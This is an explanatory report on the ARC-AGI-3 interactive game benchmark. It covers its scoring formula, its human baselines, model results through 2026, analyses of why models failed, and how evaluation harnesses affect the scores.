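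A game can offer up to seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell of the grid. According to ARC Prize's documentation, four of the keys roughly correspond to up, down, left and right, while the fifth might rotate an object in one game and pick one up in another. Players know which moves a game accepts but not what each move does. At launch, the prompt for AI models began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise covered only how replies would be handled. The games are named with four-character codes such as ls20 because, *ARC-AGI-3* explains, a descriptive title could give away the goal.

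Every game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. Players must finish each level to reach the next. They may restart the current level at any time, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a restart counts as a move.

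### One game from the first move

The public game ls20 uses only the four direction keys. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe its mechanics. A first-time player might get through level 1 like this:

1. The player presses a few keys and sees that they move an object around a map. A bar on the screen gets shorter with every move.
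2. The player notices a symbol that works as a key and a second symbol on what turns out to be the exit. The two have different shapes.
3. The player steers the object onto another item on the map, and the key changes shape.
4. The player guesses that the key has to match the exit, and returns to the item until it does.
5. The player goes to the exit and the next level appears. If the bar had run out first, the level would have started again.

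Reaching the new level is the only confirmation that the guess in step 4 was right. Level 2 adds items that refill the bar, and in level 3 the key's colour matters too. *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, a blog post by someone who played the game, reports that the key's rotation must also match. In the last level of the 2025 version, the player could see only part of the map.

ARC Prize says that the games test four abilities, all of which this level requires:

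- Exploration is getting information by acting, as when the player tries the keys and visits unfamiliar items.
- Modelling is turning what one has seen into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next. Here, the player learns that visiting a certain item changes the key.
- Goal-setting is deciding what to aim for when nobody has named a goal, such as bringing a matching key to the exit.
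- Planning and execution means finding a route to the goal before the bar runs out, and changing the plan if something unexpected happens.

A player can have some of these abilities without the others. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never worked out that it had to turn the bucket before pouring or dipping, and it scored 0%. ARC Prize doesn't score the four abilities separately, so the only way to tell which one a player lacked is to watch a replay of the game.

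### What the 2025 preview taught

ARC Prize tested the format in July 2025 with three public games and a month-long contest on three hidden ones. It ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of moves only to break ties, which favoured programs that could try an enormous number of moves.

One of these was the graph-based explorer that Rudakov and colleagues built. It uses no language model and no training. It draws up a map of the game's possible states and works through it systematically:

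1. The program divides the picture into connected areas of a single colour, which are likely to be objects. It ignores anything that looks like a status bar, because otherwise it would mistake every change in the bar for a new state of the game.
2. In games that use clicks, it sorts these areas into five groups by size, shape and colour, so that it can try the most likely buttons first. This leaves far fewer options than the 4,096 cells a player could click on.
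3. It gives every distinct picture an identifier and records which move leads from one picture to another.
4. If the current picture has an untried move in the top group, the program picks one at random. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a picture that has one.
5. When no such moves remain anywhere it can reach, it includes the next group.

The method depends on the games being deterministic, which means that the same move in the same state always has the same result.

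ARC Prize allowed each entry eight hours at ten moves per second for the three hidden games, which comes to 288,000 moves, or up to 96,000 per game. The explorer used 278,158 moves, completed 12 levels and came third, despite a programming error that made it repeatedly restart the same level. In the researchers' own full-length runs, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in all six games. With only 4,000 moves per game, it completed 19. It got stuck in ls20 from level 3 onwards, where there were too many possible states to work through.

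ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) also gives each entry a preliminary efficiency score, which compares its moves on each completed level with people's moves.

| Entry | Method | Levels | Moves | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | neural network that learns which moves change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | map of states, with a network that ranks moves | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
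| Graph-based explorer | map of states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as the graph-based explorer but would have come second on efficiency. Even so, its language model may not have understood the games well. Rudakov and colleagues found that a program making 4,000 random moves per game completed six of the hidden levels, one more than Fluxonian did with about the same number of moves. Completing levels was therefore weak evidence that a program had learned anything.

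ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by brute force. For the full version, it required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten after a million random moves in automatic tests. It also aimed for levels that a random player would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorials can be easier, and a random player clears the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. ARC Prize also changed the main score to include efficiency.

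### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level that the AI system completes, the formula is:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

"Human moves" is a baseline measured by testing people. If the baseline is 10 moves and the AI system takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%.

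The second case cannot arise in an official test, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as people need. In this example, that would be after 50 moves, and the level would count as 0. A model that finishes exactly at the limit gets 4% for the level. ARC Prize introduced the cut-off to save money, since a full test of a leading model could cost tens of thousands of dollars in early 2026. The cut-off lowers a model's score on that level by less than 4 percentage points, but it also keeps the model from playing the later levels, which count for more.

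The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates this with a five-level game, which is shorter than any real one. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
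| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 6.15 ÷ 15 = 41%. If the system had also finished level 5 in 50 moves, its score would have been 74%. A game score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so a system that finishes only the first four levels can get at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, however few moves it makes. The overall result is the plain average of the game scores.

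### Why moves count and thinking does not

Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason at any length or run its own programs without lowering its score.

ARC Prize counts moves because they stand for the experience in Chollet's formula. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that one could also measure data, time, computing power or risk, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to let the number of moves stand for all of them. Counting moves works the same way for a person and a machine, and it also exposes brute force, which the preview's ranking had rewarded.

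The number of moves is a poor measure of computing power. A system that has worked out the rules of a game can simulate thousands of sequences of moves and play only the shortest one that works. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes an agent that does this by writing search programs in Python. On the levels it cleared in one run, its median number of moves was 23% below the human baseline. People in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad and no way to run programs, and they had at most half an hour per game.

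The costs also differ greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports spending $26,098 to test that model with a minimal interface, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game, not counting bonuses. It publishes a model's costs next to its score, but the time taken to work out a move does not affect RHAE.

Unlike Chollet's formula, RHAE does not correct for what a player knew beforehand. If practice on similar games helps a model work out a new game in fewer moves, its score goes up.

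### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for their skill at puzzles or mention AI to them. The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, and later accounts round the number to about 500.

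Each session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received between $115 and $140 for attending and another $5 for every game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and were asked to stop after 20 minutes, with a strict limit of 30. On average they got through about nine games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize probably made people look slightly better than they were by not counting attempts of 30 moves or fewer and by excluding participants who rushed through the hard games to get to easier ones. The bonus may have made people look less efficient, because it rewarded them for finishing more games in the time available, not for saving moves. A participant in a hurry might try a move just to see what it does, when a minute's thought would have made it unnecessary.

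About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. If a game failed, its developer could study recordings of the attempts to see where people got stuck, then revise the game.

### The baseline and the April 2026 rescoring

ARC-AGI-3 has used two human baselines. At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of moves among the roughly ten testers. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The median covers only people who finished the level. If their number is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle move counts.

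Suppose ten people try a level and six finish it. The second-best needs 24 moves, which is the old baseline, and the fourth-best needs 32, which is the new baseline. The table shows what each person would score if ARC Prize scored them like an AI system.

| Tester | Moves | Score under the old rules | Score under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 100% | 115% |
| Second | 24 | 100% | 115% |
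| Third | 28 | 73% | 115% |
| Fourth | 32 | 56% | 100% |
| Fifth | 40 | 36% | 64% |
| Sixth | 64 | 14% | 25% |
| Four others | did not finish | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | | 38% | 53% |

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, a baseline close to the best performance penalised players for bad luck. In at least one level, an early choice that the player could not have known to be wrong made it impossible to match the lowest number of moves. Second, a player who did much better than the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the good levels could not make up for the bad one.

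ARC Prize put the overall effect at about half a percentage point. The new baseline is clearly more lenient when many people finish a level, but it makes no difference when only two or three do, because the median is then also the second-best result. According to ARC Prize's figures, no more than three testers completed the last level in five of the 25 public games. The last levels have the greatest weight, and on those a model still has to match a rather select group of people.

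With the higher maximum, an AI system can now score 100% without matching the median person's efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means it has. In a game with five levels, for example, a system can take 58% more moves than the median person on level 3 and still get 100% if it scores 115% on the other four levels.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The AI figure is an RHAE score, but the human figure means that for every game, at least two people completed all the levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that people and machines were not being measured on the same scale.

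People completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) listed in ARC Prize's table for the 25 public games. All ten testers finished r11l, but only six of 13 finished ls20 and two of 14 finished bp35. Many testers who didn't finish a game had completed most of its levels, so their RHAE scores would have been above zero, but an average tester would have scored well below 100%.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure means that humans can solve every game, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize later worded this more carefully, calling the games "100% solvable by humans" and the testers a "small uncontrolled panel" of around ten people per game.

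### Disputes over inputs and squaring

Critics have objected that people see a coloured picture, while models were given the cells as numbers. ARC Prize replies that both "received identical information", because they got the same prompt and the same list of available moves. The content is the same, but, as with the grid puzzles, models may find it harder to take in as numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend mainly on how well a model perceives the grid, not on how well it plans.

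ARC Prize's answer to this relies on an experiment with software from Duke University. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the software, using the same input format, so the format contains all the information needed to play. But the software also let the model run Python code to extract information from earlier frames, which may have made up for difficulty in reading them. A better argument is that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% through a plain interface without such tools, so the format at least does not make success impossible.

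The other main complaint is about the formula. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* compares the claim about humans and AI to "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. It argues that the metric guarantees humans a high score, penalizes anything below human level and is close to pass or fail. The penalty is steep, since a system that needs 41% more moves than the baseline loses half the credit for a level.

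ARC Prize argues that without squaring, a system taking twice as many moves as a person would still get 50%, making it hard to distinguish near-human play from much less efficient play. It also says it was inspired by a standard measure in robot navigation. That measure divides the shortest path's length by that of the path taken and does not square the result, so it is a precedent for scoring efficiency but not for the steep penalty.

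Squaring does not explain why models did so badly at launch. The best model scored 0.37%, and without squaring it could have scored at most about 6%, the square root of 0.37%. Its low score also did not come from completing many levels inefficiently. If the cut-off was five times the scoring baseline, each completed level earned at least 4% of its full credit, so the completed levels made up at most about 9% of the total weight. The comparison with "100%" exaggerated the gap between models and a typical person, but the gap was large by any of these measures.

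momom2 is right that the formula says little about performance above the human level. A system reaches the maximum for a level by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline, and it gains nothing by using half as many. When GPT-6 Astra did use about half as many moves as people on average, ARC Prize had to report this separately, because the score could not show it.

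## ARC-AGI-3 results from March to December 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored about 0.5% on the semi-private games. The best score rose to 62.7% by September and about 79% by November. ARC Prize attributes the rise to better reasoning, and its recordings show newer models working out rules that older ones missed. Others suspect that developers trained their models on similar games once the format was public.

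### The scores

All scores in the table are for the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
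| June | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| by July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The first score is from the April revision of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which used the new scoring rules. The best score at launch was 0.37% under the original rules. The last score is less certain than the others because it is second-hand. The blogger thezvi reports it in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* as a verified result and the highest so far with the Standard harness.

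OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The next day, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100%. This score probably does not belong in the table. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize's second test condition, which uses the provider's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long histories. A score of 100% would be a small gain over that result but a very large one over 62.7%.

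The first three scores are too low to rank the models. In a six-level game, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, so a model that completes the first level of one such game, out of the 55 semi-private games, as efficiently as the median person adds about 0.09 percentage points to its total score. GPT-5.5's score is equivalent to completing about five first levels this efficiently, and Opus 4.7's is equivalent to about two.

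ARC Prize also changed its prompt between May and June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread on X, explains that the GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only their next move, such as "ACTION1". These replies left the models no notes to use later. The new prompt explicitly states that the model's text will be carried forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because doing so would have cost an estimated $40,000, so the table may understate what GPT-5.5 could do.

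The later scores depend on how much the models reasoned. According to *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize had time to test that model only at its high reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its high setting and 62.7% at its maximum setting. Each provider defines its own settings, so the same label need not mean the same amount of reasoning.

Astra's score did not rise steadily with reasoning effort. It was 17.5% at the low setting but 35.2% with reasoning switched off, and ARC Prize offers no explanation. The maximum setting was the cheapest of the six, at $26,098, while the others cost $37,317 to $49,791. This is probably because a model that understands a game makes fewer moves, and each move costs money.

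In September, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these scores came from different harnesses and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. It adds that Chollet gave Astra's like-for-like score as 66% in a post, but it treats ARC Prize's published table as the primary record. The like-for-like comparison still omits Opus 5. Astra roughly doubled the best previous score with the Standard harness, which is impressive but far less than the eightfold increase suggested by the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

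### Why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by these two models on the public games. ARC Prize wrote down a winning strategy for each game, then had two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and look for patterns across games. A person checked the findings. The study describes three kinds of error.

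In the most common failure, a model noticed what a move did but not what it was for. Opus 4.7's failure with the bucket and paint in cd82 was one example. In the game cn04, Opus discovered by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it. But it wrongly thought the goal was to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was relying on signs of progress in the top row that had nothing to do with winning. It scored 0% on this game too.

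The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and Boulder Dash. In ls20, where the player has to make a key match the exit, GPT-5.5 considered whether it was playing Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning: "The central object might be the ball." GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20.

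A wrong first guess does little harm if the player soon drops it, but according to ARC Prize, these models built a whole theory of the game on a slight visual resemblance and then wasted moves testing it. Chollet's formula corrects for the advantage of prior knowledge, but here that knowledge was a handicap.

A model could win a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves even though it wrongly inferred that clicking on a spot teleported its character there. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes. Opus treated its first win as proof of its theory, concluded that it had to click each target to fill it, and did not correct the mistake. It scored 2.04% on the game.

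Each level depends on what the player learned in earlier ones, so this third error can ruin a whole game. A similar problem occurs in the grid puzzles, where a rule that fits the examples by coincidence can still produce a correct grid. The games expose such a rule more reliably, because the player has to keep using it in levels where the coincidence no longer holds.

ARC Prize writes that Opus "had the wrong compression", meaning that it confidently settled on a short, false rule to explain what it had seen, while GPT-5.5 "failed to compress" and did not arrive at a rule. In the game ar25, where objects move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirroring but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi, and never settled on a plan. In ka59, it correctly identified two targets and a second character it could switch to, but didn't use this information.

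This contrast may partly result from how ARC Prize ran the study. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe how it interpreted the game and what it might try next. Such instructions probably make a model list more possibilities. The article also does not count how often each error occurred, so while it is good evidence that the errors happened, it is weaker evidence about which of them kept the scores so low.

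### What later models did differently

Opus 4.8 worked out rules faster. By the fifth frame of ar25, it had inferred that a blue object and an orange one were mirror images across column 31, because the blue one moved three cells left whenever the orange one moved three cells right. It finished the level in 24 moves.

ARC Prize says that Opus 4.7 needed 136 moves for the same level and never put the rule into words. But in a study a month earlier, ARC Prize had credited Opus 4.7 with understanding the mirrored movement by step 4. The two accounts may describe different runs. If so, one recording is not enough to show what a model can or cannot understand.

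In the game dc22, Opus 4.7 made 295 moves and restarted 17 times without finding out which object it controlled. Opus 4.8 discovered that switches connected the parts of the maze and finished three levels. It then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, repeating the same clicks and going through five theories that contradicted one another. Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at finding rules, but it still could not tell which of its beliefs the new level had disproved.

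Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, which brought the number beaten by any model to six of 25. It did at least as well as people on four of the five, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize noticed that Opus 5 translated the games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

ar25 can show why this might help, though the following numbers are invented. If two objects are mirror images about column 31, their column numbers always add up to 62. When one is in column 20, the other is in column 42, and when the first moves to column 17, the second moves to column 45. For any mirror line a, the rule is:

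second column = 2 × a − first column

In the second level of ar25, the player can move the mirror line. Opus 4.7 had discovered this by step 227, but then began imagining rules about punching holes. A player who knows the equation can apply everything learned in the first level and change only the value of a. The equation also predicts exactly where the second object will land, so a single move can disprove it.

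Astra developed a compact notation for its notes. ARC Prize gives examples from the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink. Astra referred to each colour by its number and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in the required order. It also kept a list of the cells to click for each operation. In one note from another game, wa30, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

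ARC Prize had seen other models write similar notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Such notes are especially useful with the Standard harness, where a model loses whatever it does not write down, and they can preserve a plan for hundreds of moves. Nobody has tested whether the notation caused the high scores. Astra may instead have understood the games better and written clearer notes as a result.

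ARC Prize also observed Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness by outside researchers that lets a model run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. This fourth program addresses the third error in the study of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because it can reveal a wrong theory even when the player is winning. PRO-LONG results reflect both the model and its tools, so they are not comparable with the human testers' results.

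### Astra's moves compared with people's

With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had "matched and surpassed human parity" in action efficiency.

Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as people do. Opus 5, for example, played four of its five newly solved games at human level or better. A model's score therefore depends mostly on how many games and levels it understands, and much less on how efficiently it plays them. Before the launch, ARC Prize had thought that an AI system able to solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person. That remains true of brute-force programs.

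The comparison covers only moves, and the testers, unlike Astra, had limited time and little reason to save moves. The baseline is a median, so the result does not mean that Astra beat the best testers. ARC Prize reports the 96% figure only for the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, it must have left many levels unfinished or used many more moves to finish them.

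These caveats matter less for whether Astra can learn from little experience. Astra won in half as many moves, so it had half as many chances to see how the game works. Its advantage may have come partly from thinking longer about each observation, which is a legitimate way to learn from fewer of them. The result would be less impressive if Astra relied on knowledge of similar games from its training.

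### Whether developers trained for the games

Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so well. The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained the model for this kind of game, since it developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 was public. People could have labelled useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, could then have encouraged Opus 5 to explore and correct its mistakes. The Decoder stresses that this would not require training on the actual test games and that it has no proof that this happened.

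The timing is weak evidence, because ARC Prize had already shown the format to the public in July 2025. One of the preview games was ls20, and GPT-5.5 still misidentified it as Breakout in the spring of 2026. A public format evidently helps little unless a developer uses it, though GPT-5.5's training data may also have contained little about the preview.

The best independent evidence comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically indistinguishable from Anthropic's own Fable 5 and from Kimi K3, an open model. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

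In one game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by experiment. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

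Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a game with common mechanics may not test novelty, and that a lower score on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total score. Since Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, he thought only detailed results from more unfamiliar games could show how broad the improvement was. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

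Kamradt has an interest in defending his own benchmark, but his reply is reasonable. Witness is one person's private test, and The Decoder does not report how many games it contains, how Ning scores them or how well people do, so it is hard to know how much can be concluded from two games.

The sizes of the gains are also hard to compare, because ARC-AGI-3's formula exaggerates improvement at this stage. A model that finishes three of the six levels in every game, taking twice as many moves as the human baseline, scores 7%. If its successor finishes five levels in as many moves as the baseline, it scores 71%, about ten times as much. A benchmark that counted only completed levels would show a rise from 50% to 83%. The formula can therefore produce a much larger jump without any special training.

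ARC Prize relies on its withheld games to rule out memorisation of particular games. As Faisal puts it, "Due to a hidden hold-out set, these games can't be memorized." The public results also suggest that Opus 5 had not memorised particular games. It completed no more than six of the 25 public games, which anyone could have used for training, and it would probably have completed more if Anthropic had drilled it on them.

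Even though some games are withheld, a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for practice, as with the grid puzzles. A model trained on them would learn that a shrinking bar usually limits its moves, and that a small pattern in the corner may be the target. Players have to discover this kind of thing in ls20 and cd82, and the model would carry what it learned over to games it had never seen.

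According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, which let the model explore, plan and act more independently in unfamiliar games. The recordings support this description of how Opus 5 played, but they can't show where the ability came from, because a model trained on many similar games would also explore and plan better.

The human baseline also reflects prior experience, since many of the testers had presumably played video games and knew that levels get harder and that keys open things. But their experience came from ordinary games, while a developer can produce games designed to resemble the test.

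Opus 5's gains on Witness suggest that its reasoning improved generally, while the rules it stated before its first move suggest that familiarity also helped. How much each contributed is unknown, as it is for Astra and Fable 5.2, whose developers had even longer to prepare. Ning expects a progression like the one in programming, where models first mastered HumanEval, an early set of short exercises, then coding competitions with frequently updated problems, and finally became useful as coding agents. On this view, models are first trained for ARC-AGI-3 and gain broader ability as developers cover more unusual cases. This would still be progress, but developers would be doing much of the adapting.

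### A milestone but not AGI

In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI quoted Kamradt as calling the model the best that ARC Prize had tested and "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". ARC Prize called the results "a major milestone worth celebrating" in its report on the test.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove this ability. TNW reports that its co-founder Knoop wrote, "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Astra fell well short of that, and so did Fable 5.2 if its reported 79% is correct.

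The report names several limits of the benchmark: the games have a narrow format, their mechanics always work the same way, and each has a fixed, reachable goal. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A player in ls20 has to discover the goal, but can be sure that one exists and that the game will confirm it by moving on to the next level. Someone starting an unfamiliar job may get no such confirmation, and can't always undo a failed experiment by restarting.

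ARC Prize has said little about a successor to ARC-AGI-3. In its September report, it does not mention ARC-AGI-4 by name, but says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Both would need a different kind of scoring. ARC-AGI-3 can compare the number of moves a model and a person make because both have the same fixed goal, which a test of innovation would lack.

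## What the surrounding software contributes to ARC-AGI-3 scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and up to 99.9% with another. The second harness gave the model a better memory of its own play but contained no hints about the games. Other harnesses let a model write programs or search a complete record of its play. Researchers disagree about how much of these scores to credit to the model.

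### The Duke test

ARC Prize decided at launch to exclude specially built harnesses from its official ranking, partly because of a test it had run beforehand. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses and gave them three public games to work with: ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. The harnesses helped a lot in some games and not at all in others. The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it.

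ARC Prize concluded that a harness's success on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. The Decoder likewise described the result as 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that ARC Prize says it gave the researchers. Unless they had seen the tr87 variant some other way, both games were new to them. bp35 is also one of the hardest public games for people. The test is good evidence that a harness can work in one game and fail in another, but the two scores are weak evidence about whether the Duke team had fitted its software to games it knew.

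ARC Prize set up a separate community leaderboard for results with custom harnesses. Anyone can submit a score there, and ARC Prize normally does not verify it.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model does not learn from one request to the next unless someone retrains it, so any information it uses about the current game has to be in the text the harness sends with each request. A reasoning model also writes private reasoning before its visible reply, which the harness may or may not include in the next request.

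The game ls20, in which the player has to change a key's shape until it matches the exit, can illustrate the difference. Suppose that before its 30th move, a model works out that a certain item turns the key through four shapes in a fixed order, and that two more visits will produce the right one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness handled memory at that time. In this example, it would work as follows:

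1. The harness sends the model a short prompt, the earlier part of the session and the current board, all as text.
2. The model reasons privately and works out the order of the shapes. It then replies with a move and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness makes the move, saves the visible reply and discards the private reasoning.
4. For move 31, the harness sends the new board along with earlier boards and replies. If the model wrote "two more visits, then the exit", it can carry on. If it wrote only the move, it has to work out the order of the shapes again.
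5. Once the saved text exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A board has 4,096 cells, so 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 boards. By the middle of a game, the model can no longer see the start, or its early notes unless it has copied them into later replies. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a structured reply must contain exactly one move, so the model can't submit a whole route while it still remembers the plan.

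Retained reasoning changes step 3 by keeping the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the theory about the four shapes is still there at move 31 even if the model never wrote it in a note. Compaction changes step 5 by replacing older messages with a summary. The boards from the first visits to the item may be gone, but the summary can record what the model learned from them. It can also leave out something that matters later.

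A code sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run programs and store files, gives the model another kind of memory. If the harness saves every board and move in a file, the model can write a short program at move 300 to find every time the key changed shape. The file can be much longer than the model could read at once, because the model only has to read the search results.

### OpenAI's two settings

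GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model could finish the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined some of the model's attempts and found that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI attributed this to the loss of private reasoning and older messages. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex run them that way.

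In a post on 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported what happened when it turned on retained reasoning and compaction:

| Games | Official harness | Both settings on |
|---|---|---|
| 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| 55 semi-private games | 7.8% | no result |

"Tripled" in the title refers to the public games, where the score rose by a factor of 2.9. The 38.3% and the official 7.8% come from different games, so the almost fivefold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games, on which Sol had done worse than on the public ones, so comparing it with Sol's 38.3% does not establish which model was better.

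Sol also produced a sixth as many output tokens with the two settings because, according to OpenAI, it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. In a game OpenAI showed in a video, Sol finished all six levels, while no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's recordings that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The settings raised Sol's score from just over a quarter of that estimate to about four-fifths of it. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, but others can repeat the experiment because the games are public and the settings are available to OpenAI's customers.

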